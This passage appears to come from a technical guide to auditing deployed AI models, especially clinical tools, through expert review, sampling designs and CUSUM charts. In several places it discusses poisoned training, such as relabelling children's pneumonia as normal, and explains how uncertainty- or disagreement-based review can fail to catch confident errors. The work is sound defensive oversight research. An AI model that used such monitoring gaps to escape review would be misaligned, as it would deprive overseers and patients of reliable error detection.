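The myeloma figure looks low partly because it doesn't count most of the questions on which the oncologists failed to agree outright. They agreed outright on 326 of 500 questions. The researchers dropped 31 others, nearly all because both oncologists had abstained, and sent the remaining 143 to the adjudicator. Only 64 of those 143 involved an error or a different clinical conclusion, which is 13.6% of the 469 questions that weren't dropped. The AI system made 57 errors on the same 469 questions, or 12.2%.

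Moll and colleagues call the system's 12.2% error rate comparable to the oncologists' 13.6% disagreement rate, but either of the two oncologists on each question could have caused a disagreement. If exactly one was wrong each time, the average oncologist erred on about 6.8% of questions, roughly half the system's rate, although this ignores mistakes that both made. The two rates also don't measure severity, where the gap is wider. The adjudicator judged 33 of the system's 57 errors clinically significant, compared with 12 of the 64 disagreements between oncologists.

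Experts also disagree about how severe an error is. A second oncologist regraded 46 of the system's departures from the answer key, and agreement between the two gradings (kappa) was 0.67 with six categories and 0.80 when the researchers merged them into three. In *MedEvoEval* (2026), two physicians agreed on whether a diagnosis was right in 91% of 80 outputs, but chose the same grade out of five in only 71%. A baseline with a few broad grades will be more stable than one with many narrow grades.

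Disagreement also depends on how hard the questions are. The myeloma oncologists agreed on 83% of questions that needed one document and 61% of those that required weighing several sources against set criteria. A later sample with more of the harder questions would show more disagreement even if the model had not changed.

Some disagreement is avoidable. In HealthBench, physicians split on 28% of cases where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13% where nothing was uncertain and 13% where only the medicine itself was uncertain. Giving experts the full context should lower the baseline, although this kind of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Detailed marking criteria may also help. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians who used them reached an average kappa of 0.81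 against a reference from their colleagues, but individual physicians scored only 0.48 to 0.69 when judging whether an answer had applied the evidence properly.

*TASTE* shows how selecting clear cases can make experts look more consistent than they are. Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best of the AI models tested, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. This tests the models fairly on clear cases, but the remaining 23% would be the wrong baseline for an audit of ordinary proposals, where the experts' initial disagreement was 47%. With that much disagreement, an expert's rejection is almost no evidence about the model. The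 experts might have agreed more if they had had more time. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that they had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion.

### What a baseline file should record

The file should hold one entry for each verdict, with the original judgment and the result of any adjudication, because a single percentage is not enough for later comparison. From these entries, auditors can calculate abstentions, kappa, and the disagreement rate before and after adjudication. Each entry also needs a severity grade, assigned by the same written rules every time, so that auditors can see a rise in dangerous errors even when the total stays flat.

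Recording each case's topic, difficulty and patient or user group makes it possible to find a defect limited to one kind of case, such as missed pneumonia in children. Rates for small groups should be reported with the number of cases. If experts reject 3 of 20 outputs for children, the observed rate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 38%, so a later rate of 30% would be little evidence that disagreement had increased.

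The record of each review should include a code for the reviewer and their specialty, so that auditors can check whether a change in disagreement came from new staff. It should also show whether the reviewer saw the model's answer before giving their own, and whether they knew which model had produced it. The record should identify the exact model version, including its instructions and settings, because a change in any of these can alter the outputs without new training.

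## Choosing which cases experts review

An audit might have 10,000 model outputs to check and enough expert time for 300. If the auditors want to estimate how often the model is wrong overall, those 300 cases need to represent all 10,000. But a representative sample often includes few cases of a rare defect, so auditors looking for one need a sample with as many affected cases as possible, even if it represents the other outputs poorly.

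Suppose an automatic check flags 1,000 of 10,000 outputs as suspicious and passes the other 9,000 as ordinary. Experts review 150 from each group and find 30 errors among the flagged cases and 3 among the ordinary ones.

### Reweighting an unequal sample

The experts found 33 errors in 300 reviews, or 11%, but this is far too high as an estimate for the whole pool. Flagged cases make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the pool. The auditors have to give each group's error rate the weight that the group has in the pool:

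(0.9 × 3/150) + (0.1 × 30/150) = 1.8% + 2.0% = 3.8%

Counting how many cases each review represents gives the same result. An ordinary case had a 1 in 60 chance of review, so each of the 3 errors represents 60 cases, or 180 altogether. A flagged case had a 15% chance, so each of the 30 errors represents about 6.7 cases, or 200 altogether. The total is 380 errors in 10,000 outputs. The auditors therefore need to record every case's chance of selection when they draw the sample.

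Reweighting also magnifies the experts' mistakes. One more wrong rejection of an ordinary output would raise the estimate from 3.8% to 4.4%, while one more among the flagged outputs would raise it by less than 0.1 percentage points. Adjudicators with little time should therefore start with the rejected cases that were least likely to be sampled.

The simplest alternative is uniform sampling, which gives every case the same chance of review and needs no reweighting. In stratified sampling, the auditors divide the pool into groups and sample each one separately. They can review the same proportion of every group, or a larger proportion of the groups whose verdicts vary more. The standard rule for varying the proportion is Neyman allocation, which makes the number of reviews in a group proportional to W × S, where W is the group's share of the pool and S is the standard deviation of its verdicts.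 For a group with error rate r, S is the square root of r(1 − r), which is 0.14 for the ordinary cases and 0.40 for the flagged ones. W × S is then 0.126 for the ordinary cases and 0.040 for the flagged ones, so the ordinary cases should get about 76% of the reviews.

The table compares five ways to allocate the 300 reviews, assuming true error rates of 2% and 20%. The last column gives the standard error, which is roughly how far the estimated overall error rate typically is from the true one.

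| Design | Ordinary cases reviewed | Flagged cases reviewed | Errors found, on average | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | About 270 | About 30 | 11 | 1.09 |
| Stratified, proportional | 270 | 30 | 11 | 1.04 |
| Stratified, Neyman | 228 | 72 | 19 | 0.94 |
| Stratified, equal split | 150 | 150 | 33 | 1.06 |
| Flagged cases only | 0 | 300 | 60 | No estimate possible |

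Auditors find three times as many errors with the equal split as with the uniform sample, but their estimate of the overall error rate is hardly any better. They find the most errors by reviewing only flagged cases, but then they learn nothing about the other 90% of the pool.

### Sampling by uncertainty or by disagreement

A common way to flag cases is to pick those where the model is least sure of its answer. Another is to look for signs that a person or another model would answer differently.

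*AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (Sanchez, Alford and colleagues, 2023) presents a design of the latter kind for DrAid, a tool that reads chest X-rays in Vietnamese hospitals. DrAid predicts whether each of 21 findings, such as a fracture or a collapsed lung, is present. A second model would predict whether the radiologist will disagree with DrAid about a finding. If the second model predicts disagreement about a serious finding, the radiologist would have to answer yes or no for that finding before submitting the report. If it predicts agreement that a finding is absent, the screen would not list that finding.

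Sanchez and colleagues simulated the second model instead of training it, using weighted coin flips on the records of 9,775 patients to decide which disagreements it would predict. In the main simulation, it correctly predicted 80% of disagreements and falsely flagged 3% of agreements, and the radiologists' estimated workload fell by 4.8%. When it falsely flagged 10% of agreements, the estimated workload rose by 12%. These estimates depend on assumed times for each on-screen action.

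False alarms matter so much because disagreement was rare. It averaged 5.3% per finding in the study's table, but 6.5% in its text. At 5.3%, about 60% of the predicted disagreements would be real in the main simulation, but only 31% with the higher false alarm rate. Automation bias may also have contributed to the low disagreement, since the radiologists could see DrAid's predictions as they worked. One radiologist had read more than 99% of the X-rays, so a model trained on these records would mostly learn that person's habits.

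This approach can also miss new corruption, because a model trained on past disagreements learns where experts disputed the system when it was sound. If corrupted training later makes the system miss pneumonia in children, the disagreement model will have no examples of that failure. It would presumably predict agreement on those cases, so they would not be selected for expert review.

Comparing a model's answers with those of a second AI model can help reviewers find new errors. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen et al., 2025) gave cases a higher chance of selection where the second model's predictions differed more from those of the model under test. The paper tested this on four text-classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive. In the median setting, the error in estimated performance was 32% lower than with uniform samples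 of the same size. The second model could be a tenth of the size of the model under test.

In one setting the method did much worse, and Berrada and colleagues traced the failure to wrong labels in the dataset. Of the 45 cases that the tested model seemed to get most badly wrong, 75% were mislabeled. Both models were probably confident in the right answer for these cases, so the sampling rule gave each one a small chance of being selected and a large weight if it was. Each wrong label that was selected then caused a large error. A wrong label from an expert would have the same effect.

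Abtahi and colleagues also propose a form of disagreement-led sampling, in which radiologists review the X-rays on which successive versions of a model disagree. This depends on at least one version being free of the defect. If the versions all learned from the same corrupted data, they may agree on the wrong answer, and the X-rays that most need expert review will then look the safest.

### The LURE estimator

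Auditors need not sort cases into groups at all. They can give each case its own chance of selection and change the chances as verdicts come in, which Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, call active testing. To remove the bias this creates, they use the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, which Farquhar and two co-authors had devised for choosing training data. Experts review one case at a time, without repeats, and the estimate is a weighted average:

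R̂ = (1/n) × Σ vₖLₖ, summed over k = 1 to n

vₖ = 1 + [(N − n)/(N − k)] × [1/((N − k + 1)qₖ) − 1]

Here R̂ is the estimated error rate for the whole pool, N is the number of cases in it, n is the number of reviews, and k numbers the reviews in order from 1 to n. Lₖ is the loss on the kth case reviewed, which is 1 if the output was wrong and 0 if it was right (auditors could also use a severity score). qₖ is the probability of drawing that case from the N − k + 1 cases still unreviewed, and vₖ is the resulting weight.

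Under uniform sampling, qₖ equals 1/(N − k + 1), every weight is 1, and R̂ is the ordinary average. On the first of 300 draws from a pool of 10,000, a case with ten times the uniform chance of selection gets a weight of about 0.13, and a case with a tenth of the uniform chance gets about 9.7. The fraction (N − n)/(N − k) shrinks the correction as experts review more of the pool, and if they review all of it, every weight is 1.

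The best probability of selecting a case for review increases with its expected loss. Ignoring the small adjustment for pool size, the first case drawn contributes L/(Nq) to the estimated error rate, where L is the case's loss, N is the number of cases in the pool, and q is the case's probability of selection. If the auditors knew every loss in advance, they could set each case's q to its loss divided by the sum of all losses. Whichever case they drew, L/(Nq) would then equal the sum of the losses divided by N, which is the true error rate, so one review would be enough. If they choose q poorly, they seldom sample likely errors, and when they do, the large weight on such a case distorts the estimate.

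In practice, auditors can only estimate each loss. Kossen and colleagues use a second model to estimate the expected loss and sample in proportion to it. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues note in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) that the square root of the expected squared loss is a better guide when the loss is uncertain. For right-or-wrong verdicts, this is the square root of the chance of error. An output with a 16% chance of being wrong should therefore be four times, rather than sixteen times, as likely to go to an expert as one with a 1% chance.

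### Active inference

LURE's average includes only cases that experts have reviewed. Active inference also uses an AI grader's guess about every case in the pool, and the expert verdicts correct those guesses. With the letters adapted to an audit, the estimator that Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, use for an average is:

θ̂ = (1/N) × Σ [fᵢ + (yᵢ − fᵢ) × rᵢ/πᵢ], summed over i = 1 to N

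θ̂ is the estimated error rate, N is again the size of the pool, and i identifies a case. The AI grader's predicted probability that output i is wrong is fᵢ. The expert's verdict is yᵢ, with 1 for wrong and 0 for right. If an expert reviews the case, rᵢ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The chance of review is πᵢ.

An unreviewed case adds only the grader's estimated chance of error to the sum. Suppose the grader's estimate for a case is 0.1, the case has a 5% chance of review, and an expert reviews it and finds an error. The case then adds 0.1 + 0.9/0.05, or 18.1. This large number makes up for errors the grader probably missed in similar cases that nobody reviewed.

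Leaving out such a correction can be worse than ignoring the AI grader. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 2,361 social science hypotheses using labels from language models. With 100 human labels alone, about 10% of tests found an effect that did not exist. Mixing human and AI labels without a correction raised this to 30–40%. Corrections reduced false findings but raised the rate of missed real effects by as much as 60 percentage points. For an auditor, the equivalent would be fewer false alarms but more missed defects.

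The uncertainty of the active-inference estimate depends on (yᵢ − fᵢ)² × (1/πᵢ − 1), averaged over the pool. If the expected squared error of the grader's guess is 0.25, the expected value of this term is 2.25 at a 10% chance of review and 24.75 at a 1% chance. With a fixed number of reviews, auditors minimize the average by making πᵢ proportional to the square root of the expected value of (yᵢ − fᵢ)², as long as no probability exceeds 1.

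This rule uses the grader's expected error, whereas LURE uses the audited model's. If the grader correctly predicts with certainty that an output is wrong, an expert's review adds nothing to the active-inference estimate. Auditors who want confirmed examples of the defect would still want that output reviewed.

### What the newer methods save

Kossen and colleagues reported that, for image classifiers, active testing gave estimates as precise as uniform sampling with about a quarter of the labels on simpler datasets and about half on a harder one. Later studies have tried to reduce the number of labels further, or to limit the damage from a bad guess about where the errors are.

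*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for dividing a budget between a cheap rater and an expensive one. In a test on comparisons between two chatbots, the method needed about 40% of the usual budget to reach a set precision, and about 50% when the data included only the cases where the cheap rater was most or least certain. But the expensive rater in both tests was another AI model. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, using the cheap rater's scores helped, but choosing cases by its uncertainty was little better than choosing them at random.

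Their theory also suggests that when errors are rare, a cheap rater, such as an AI grader, must be very accurate to be useful. Under the version with one fixed rate of expert review, its average squared error must be smaller than the variance of the expert verdicts. With a true error rate of 3.8%, that variance is 0.038 × 0.962, or about 0.037. An AI grader that gives yes-or-no verdicts would therefore have to differ from the experts on fewer than about 3.7% of cases, while a grader that approved every output would differ on 3.8%.

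Li and colleagues deal with unreliable uncertainty scores by mixing active and uniform sampling:

π = (1 − ρ) × π_active + ρ × π_uniform

The method estimates how well the scores track actual errors, allows for a margin of error in that estimate, and picks the value of ρ, between 0 and 1, that should give the least uncertain result. Given a good enough estimate and a large enough sample, the mixture does no worse than either active or uniform sampling alone. In a demonstration using survey data on approval of a presidential candidate, with a predictor deliberately trained on few examples, active sampling did worse than uniform sampling, and the mixture did better than both.

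Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combine LURE with predicted losses for the whole pool. From each reviewed case's loss, they subtract a multiple of the difference between its predicted loss and the pool's average predicted loss. This leaves less variation for the sample to estimate. With up to 500 labels and 1,000 repeated trials, the method's estimates were generally closer to the true average loss than those from uniform sampling or LURE alone on four numerical datasets and two sets of images. On the images, uniform sampling beat plain LURE, probably because the model guiding the selection predicted poorly which cases had high losses.

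Most of these studies compare a new method with uniform sampling, which is easy to beat. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger comparison method, which sorts outputs into ten groups by an AI grader's score, samples each group in proportion to its size, and takes the weighted average of the human verdicts. One of the paper's datasets contains 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems, with human labels for whether the cited evidence supported the answer. Three others contain human preferences between chatbot answers.

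Simple stratification into ten groups achieved most of the available reduction in squared error. Without them, the average squared error was 7% to 62% larger on the preference data, and almost three times as large for one question-answering system. With the groups, even the best fixed linear correction would have reduced squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%. Liu and colleagues calculated that correction using all the human labels, which an auditor would not have.

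The more elaborate methods usually did worse than plain stratification. With about 250 labels per system, an adaptation of Li and colleagues' robust method beat plain stratification for only four of the 19 systems, although it beat a uniform version of itself for 18. Active inference with a strict limit on labels beat plain stratification for seven. The robust method also exceeded its planned number of labels in about 48% of runs because it controls only the expected number, so it could not be used in an audit with a fixed number of expert appointments.

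Reviewing a small first batch to learn where verdicts vary had mixed results. One rule that did this lowered squared error for 17 of the 19 systems, compared with a rule that used only the grader's scores. But its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, so an alarm based on them would go off too often. Allocating labels by the grader's confidence improved the estimates for 13 of the 19 systems, but it identified the best system less often than proportional sampling did (97.2% of trials, against 99.1%). Because a sampling plan can improve estimates for single systems without improving comparisons between them, auditors comparing an old model with a new one should test their plan on that comparison.

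Proportional stratification is a sensible default for estimating an overall rate because it needs no first batch of reviews and no fitted correction. However, the groups should not be too small. On one preference dataset with 100 labels, dividing each of four task types into ten score groups left 30 of the 40 groups with only two labels each, and five score groups gave a better estimate.

### How many reviews a rare defect needs

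A sample that gives a good estimate of the overall error rate can easily contain no example of a rare defect. Let p be the share of cases that the defect affects and c the experts' catch rate. A case drawn at random is affected with probability p, and an expert who reviews an affected case rejects it with probability c. One review therefore catches the defect with probability pc and fails to catch it with probability 1 − pc. If the reviews are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − pc)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catch is:

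1 − (1 − pc)ⁿ

If a share p of cases is affected and experts catch a share c of the affected cases they review, the chance that n reviews of randomly chosen cases catch none is (1 − pc)ⁿ. Auditors who want a 95% chance of catching at least one set this to 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − pc), or roughly 3/(pc). When p is 0.5%, they need 598 reviews if experts catch every affected case they review, and about 1,361 if experts catch only 44%, a rate measured on known defects. Sampling without repeats from a small pool takes slightly fewer reviews, about 580 instead of 598 for a pool of 10,000.

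The formula also gives the smallest defect rate that a clean result can rule out. If experts caught every defective case they reviewed, 598 reviews without a catch would rule out, with 95% confidence, a defect affecting 0.5% or more of cases. If they caught only 44% of defective cases, the same result would rule out only defects affecting about 1.1% or more.

Auditors may not notice a defect after seeing only one error it caused. If the model also makes ordinary errors on 3.8% of cases, a sample of 1,361 cases will contain about 50 of them. The auditors might need to see three similar errors before suspecting a common cause, and they would have to review about 2,860 cases for a 95% chance of finding three that the defect caused.

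Targeted sampling can reduce these numbers greatly if it targets the right cases. Suppose the defect affects 50 of the 10,000 outputs in the earlier example, and experts catch 44% of the affected outputs they see. Experts reviewing a uniform sample of 300 have a slightly less than even chance of catching at least one. If they instead review 150 flagged and 150 unflagged cases, the chance is over 96% if all 50 affected outputs are among the flagged ones, but only 31% if none are. Auditors using flags that miss the defect are therefore less likely to catch it than if they had sampled uniformly.

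### Confident mistakes

Uncertainty-led sampling works poorly when the model is confident but wrong. Suppose auditors treat the model's confidence as its chance of being right and follow the square-root rule, using the variance of that prediction as the expected squared error. Experts are then about one-sixteenth as likely to review an answer given with 99.9% confidence as one given with 50% confidence, even if the more confident answer is wrong.

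Kossen and colleagues found that, for some confident mistakes by ordinary, untampered classifiers, the model's own uncertainty underestimated the loss by orders of magnitude. In one test, with a standard neural network trained on only 250 images, sampling by the network's uncertainty gave worse estimates than uniform sampling. Using a random forest, a different kind of model, to choose cases worked better. The forest could help without being more accurate than the network, as long as it made different mistakes and so exposed the network's.

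Corrupted training may make confident mistakes more common. In the most extreme version of Kulkarni and colleagues' attack, every pneumonia label for patients under 20 is changed to "no finding", so the model sees no young patients labelled with pneumonia, who might have made it less certain. If only half of the labels were changed, the conflicting examples might make the model less sure, and choosing cases by its uncertainty might work better. This method may therefore find patchy labelling errors more easily than consistent ones.

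An overconfident AI grader causes the same problem. For one system in Liu and colleagues' study, the grader rated the answers in its top-scoring group as almost certain to have good evidence, but human reviewers agreed for only 77% of them. The grader's confidence implied little variation within the group, so the allocation rule cut the group's share from 25 labels to five, and the squared error for that system rose by 71.7%. Making the grader's scores artificially more confident increased error in 26 of 27 tests.

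The usual safeguard is to give every case some chance of selection. The estimate divides by each reviewed case's chance of selection, so weighting cannot correct for cases whose chance was zero. Kossen and colleagues set a minimum probability, and Ashouritaklimi and colleagues mix in a small amount of uniform sampling. If an audit reviews 300 of 10,000 cases and draws a fifth of its review probability from uniform sampling, even the least suspicious case has a 0.6% chance. This keeps the estimate unbiased, but it is weak protection against a rare defect. If all 50 affected outputs had only that minimum chance, and reviewers caught 44% of the affected outputs they saw, the audit would catch at least one about 12% of the time. Auditors who fear a defect in outputs the model is confident about need a larger uniform share.

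### Random audits of cases nobody reads

When a model takes over part of the work completely, experts may review none of those cases. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) considers letting AI report normal chest X-rays in the UK without a radiologist. UK rules currently forbid this, but the country has a 30% shortfall of radiologists, and a company has obtained European approval for such a tool. Hospitals normally check reporting by looking for discrepancies between readings, which they can't do if no radiologist reads the X-rays that the AI classifies as normal.

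A model corrupted to miss pneumonia would label some X-rays that show pneumonia as normal. Reviewing the cases where the model is least certain would not catch these errors if it labelled them with high confidence, and reviewing only abnormal reports would never include them. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the AI has called normal. They have not tested the proposal, but they expect too few reports of harm for those reports to serve as the only check. Reading normal X-rays might also help radiologists keep their sense of what normal looks like.

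If the AI wrongly clears 0.5% of the X-rays it calls normal and radiologists catch 44% of those errors, the sample-size formula gives 1,361 random readings for a 95% chance of catching at least one error. Spread over a year, that is about 26 readings a week, and the audit would have an even chance of catching its first error after about 12 weeks.

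## Watching disagreement over time and across groups

In an audit with 26 readings a week and a normal disagreement rate of 16%, experts and the model will disagree on about four readings in a typical week. Eight disagreements in one week could be the first sign of corrupted training, or they could be due to chance. Auditors need a rule for deciding when the accumulated disagreements justify an alarm.

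Testing for a significant rise after every new verdict is a poor rule because each test is another chance for a false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested at the 5% level, after each observation, whether the gap between an AI grader's scores and human labels had changed. This procedure raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

### The CUSUM chart

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, comes from industrial quality control, and hospitals use it to monitor surgeons' results. It keeps a running score:

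S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + w_t)

S_t is the score after case t, and w_t is the weight of that case. The weight is the logarithm of the ratio between the verdict's probability if disagreement had risen and its probability if it had not. To detect a rise from 16% to 24%, each disagreement adds ln(0.24/0.16), or 0.405, and each agreement adds ln(0.76/0.84), or −0.100. If experts are wrong on 10% of cases and their errors are independent of the model's, this rise means the model's error rate has gone from 7.5% to 17.5%.

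| Case | Verdict | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree | −0.100 | 0 |
| 2 | Disagree | +0.405 | 0.405 |
| 3 | Agree | −0.100 | 0.305 |
| 4 | Agree | −0.100 | 0.205 |
| 5 | Disagree | +0.405 | 0.610 |
| 6 | Agree | −0.100 | 0.510 |
| 7 | Disagree | +0.405 | 0.915 |
| 8 | Disagree | +0.405 | 1.320 |

The alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold, h. If h is 4, four disagreements in eight cases are not enough to set it off. While disagreement stays at 16%, the weights average −0.019 per case, which keeps the score near zero. At 24%, they average +0.021, and the score climbs.

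The CUSUM score cannot fall below zero, so a long good record cannot hide a later problem. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, simulated surgeons with a normal death rate of 10% who then lost six patients in a row. Immediately after the sixth death, the CUSUM was over its limit in every simulation. A popular alternative, which adds up expected minus actual deaths with no floor, was over its limit in only 32%.

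### Thresholds and detection delay

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but slows detection. The table gives approximate averages for the chart above, assuming the score starts at zero.

| Threshold (h) | Cases between false alarms | Cases needed to detect a rise to 24% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 280 | 60 |
| 3 | 990 | 100 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 150 |
| 5 | 8,600 | 195 |

At 26 readings a week, a threshold of 4 gives a false alarm about every two years on average and a detection delay of about six weeks. The chance of at least one false alarm in any given year is about 36%, far above the 5% in the earlier Bayes' rule example, where four out of five alarms were already false. Raising the threshold to 5 cuts the yearly chance to about 15% and adds less than two weeks to the delay.

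Smaller changes take much longer to detect. With a threshold of 4, a rise to 20% would take about 400 cases to detect, partly because the weights are designed for a larger rise. Retuning the weights helps only a little. In one of Steiner and Woodall's simulations, the death rate rose from 10% to 12.5% after the first 100 patients. A CUSUM designed to detect a much larger rise was over its limit at patient 200 in 12% of runs, and they report that one designed for the actual rise would have signalled in 15%.

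General formulas for the time between false alarms and the detection delay can be far from the actual values. Flynn and Yoo (2019), in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, prove that the average time between false alarms is at least e^h cases, where h is the threshold. With a threshold of 4, this lower bound is 55 cases, but the actual average is about 3,000. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives a minimum delay for any detector of ln γ / D, where γ is the average number of cases between false alarms and D is the average evidence per case after the change. For this chart the formula gives about 377 cases, more than double the actual delay. The formula holds only in the limit of extremely rare false alarms, so it is not a true minimum for an ordinary audit.

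Li uses an e-process, an alarm with a stricter guarantee that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It works like a gambler's stake on a bet that something has changed. If nothing has changed, a stake that starts at 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the auditors look. With the weights above, each disagreement would multiply the stake by 1.5 and each agreement by 0.905. The stake has no floor, so after 500 normal cases it would typically be below a ten-thousandth, and it would then need nearly 600 cases at 24% disagreement to reach 20. Li's method changes the size of its bets as results come in, which should limit such losses.

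All these figures assume that the auditors know the normal disagreement rate. If they estimate it from 500 cases, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. If they set the chart for 16% when the true rate is 18%, a threshold of 4 would give a false alarm about every 900 cases instead of every 3,000.

This sensitivity may help explain a result in *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), which used CUSUM charts to track gaps in error rates between groups of simulated patients. False alarms and missed changes depended far more on the random set of patients generated than on the disease the model predicted. A threshold tuned on one set did not work reliably on another, so a hospital should not copy another hospital's threshold, even for the same model.

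### Adjusting for case mix

Disagreement can also rise because the cases have become harder. Suppose experts disagree with the model on 5% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones. If hard cases go from 31% to 54% of the sample, overall disagreement rises from 16% to 24% even though the model hasn't changed.

A risk-adjusted CUSUM corrects for this by giving each case its own expected rate. In the version that Steiner and Woodall recommend for surgery, p is the patient's expected risk of death and R is the increase in the odds that the chart should detect. In an audit, p would be the expected chance of disagreement on that case, and the weights would be:

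Disagreement: ln[R / (1 − p + Rp)]

Agreement: ln[1 / (1 − p + Rp)]

A rise from 16% to 24% multiplies the odds of disagreement by about 1.66. With R set to that value, a disagreement adds 0.473 to the score on an easy case but only 0.272 on a hard one. An agreement subtracts 0.032 on an easy case and 0.234 on a hard one. An increase in hard cases alone would then no longer raise the score.

Auditors should estimate the expected rates from the baseline file, using features such as topic and difficulty. The rates should also reflect how each case was chosen, since outputs flagged by an automatic check normally attract more disagreement. Even with adjusted weights, one threshold will not suit every setting. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* reports that the mix of patients can significantly change how often these charts raise false alarms. Auditors can set their own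 threshold by simulating many runs with their own mix of cases and normal rate of disagreement.

Experts' standards can change too. Auditors can detect this with the old cases they repeat to measure each expert's consistency. If experts start rejecting more of the same outputs, their standards have shifted. The check is only useful if the experts don't remember the cases.

### Searching for a local defect

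A chart of overall disagreement can miss a local defect. Suppose children make up 5% of cases, and disagreement on their X-rays rises from 16% to 60%. Overall disagreement rises only to 18.2%, and an overall chart with a threshold of 4 takes about 820 cases on average to raise an alarm. A separate chart for children needs only about 20 of their X-rays. Collecting those 20 takes about 400 readings if children make up 5% of the sample, but about 80 if auditors sample children more heavily, so that they make up a quarter of it. Li found the same problem in a simulated decline confined to one topic. A single chart for all topics never detected the milder version of the decline, even when the expensive grader scored 30% of the items, but separate charts by topic could detect it.

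If each case belongs to only one group, each verdict updates only one chart, and using separate charts leaves false alarms per case reviewed about as frequent as before. But auditors will probably want to look by age, sex, hospital and topic, and each verdict will then update several charts. With ten overlapping ways of grouping the cases, false alarms could be up to ten times as frequent, or one every 300 cases with a threshold of 4. Auditors would have to raise the threshold to about 6.2 to get back to one every 3,000, and detecting a rise to 24% in a group would then take about 250 of its cases instead of 150.

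One-off comparisons need a similar correction. If auditors test 20 unaffected groups at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so auditors would test each group at the 0.25% level. Li corrects the e-process in the same way, requiring more evidence for an alarm as the number of topics and scoring criteria grows.

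Auditors may not know which groups to test. Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, developed a way to search across all combinations of recorded features without scoring every possible group. Four features with five values each already give about 920,000 groups, such as patients aged 10 to 40 at either of two hospitals. The method adjusts one feature at a time, choosing the set of values that makes the group look most unusual, and repeats until the score stops rising.

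In an audit, a group's score would be the sum of the same case-mix-adjusted weights as in the CUSUM, with R chosen to maximize that sum. The search would add up evidence across similar cases instead of across time.

The highest score will nearly always look impressive, because the search picked it from so many. If a group has 20 cases and the normal rate is 16%, nine or more disagreements would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. Among 500 separate groups of that size, we would expect about one such result. Zhang and Neill therefore simulate many datasets in which nothing is wrong, run the whole search on each, and record the highest score. They count a finding in the real data only if its score exceeds nearly all of the simulated ones.

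One test of the method used COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. After adjusting for prior offences, the search found a group of 202 women charged with minor crimes, in half of the tool's risk categories, whose predicted reoffending rate was 38% but whose actual rate was 21%. Wider tests searched half of a dataset and checked the results on the other half. The groups found were still biased in the same direction, but by less. Auditors should therefore send experts a fresh sample from any suspicious group, since the first estimate will probably exaggerate the problem.

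A model may still have a defect in a group that raises no alarm. Roy and colleagues point out that an audit can find no gap because none exists, because the auditors looked at the wrong features, or because the group was too small. They suggest comparing each gap with the smallest one that the data could reliably detect. Auditors could report that minimum for every group, so that nobody mistakes a lack of cases for good performance.

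Comparing model versions is easier, because the auditors know when the change happened. They can give experts both versions' answers to the same cases and count only the cases where the verdicts differ. Suppose that out of 300 cases, experts reject only the old version's answer in 12 and only the new version's answer in 30. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

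### FAMOS: a test in two hospital systems

A review found that only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release, according to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025).

The closest test of a disagreement chart in hospitals is *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* by Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (September 2026). FAMOS is software that monitors AI tools inside a hospital's own network and shares only summary results. The researchers installed it at two NHS trusts (UK public hospital organisations) and ran two commercial chest X-ray tools on 898 old X-rays at one site and 564 at the other. Several authors work for Newton's Tree, which makes the software.

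Four readers at each site each judged 180 X-rays in ten sessions over three months. Two readers worked with each AI tool, and they either accepted all of the tool's findings or rejected its output. The readers at the first site were experienced radiographers qualified to report X-rays, and those at the second were radiologists in the later stages of training.

At the first site, agreement with the AI started at about 72% and showed no trend. At the second, it rose significantly, from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth according to the fitted model, so disagreement fell from about 29% to 17%. One reader's chart at the second site rose close to its upper limit and another's drifted downwards, but no reader's chart at either site crossed a limit.

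The researchers suggest in the abstract that the rise reflects automation bias. They are more cautious in the body of the paper, because nobody established the right answers and the readers may have learned when the tools were reliable. They also note that readers at the second site did the reviews alongside clinical work and on-call duties, while those at the first had dedicated sessions. The researchers did not account for how difficult the cases were.

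The lack of limit crossings is weak evidence that no reader changed, because the reader charts used a design close to one that Steiner and Woodall found slow to detect a change that starts partway through monitoring. Each chart showed a running total of differences from the normal agreement rate. The total could fall below zero, and the limits were curved.

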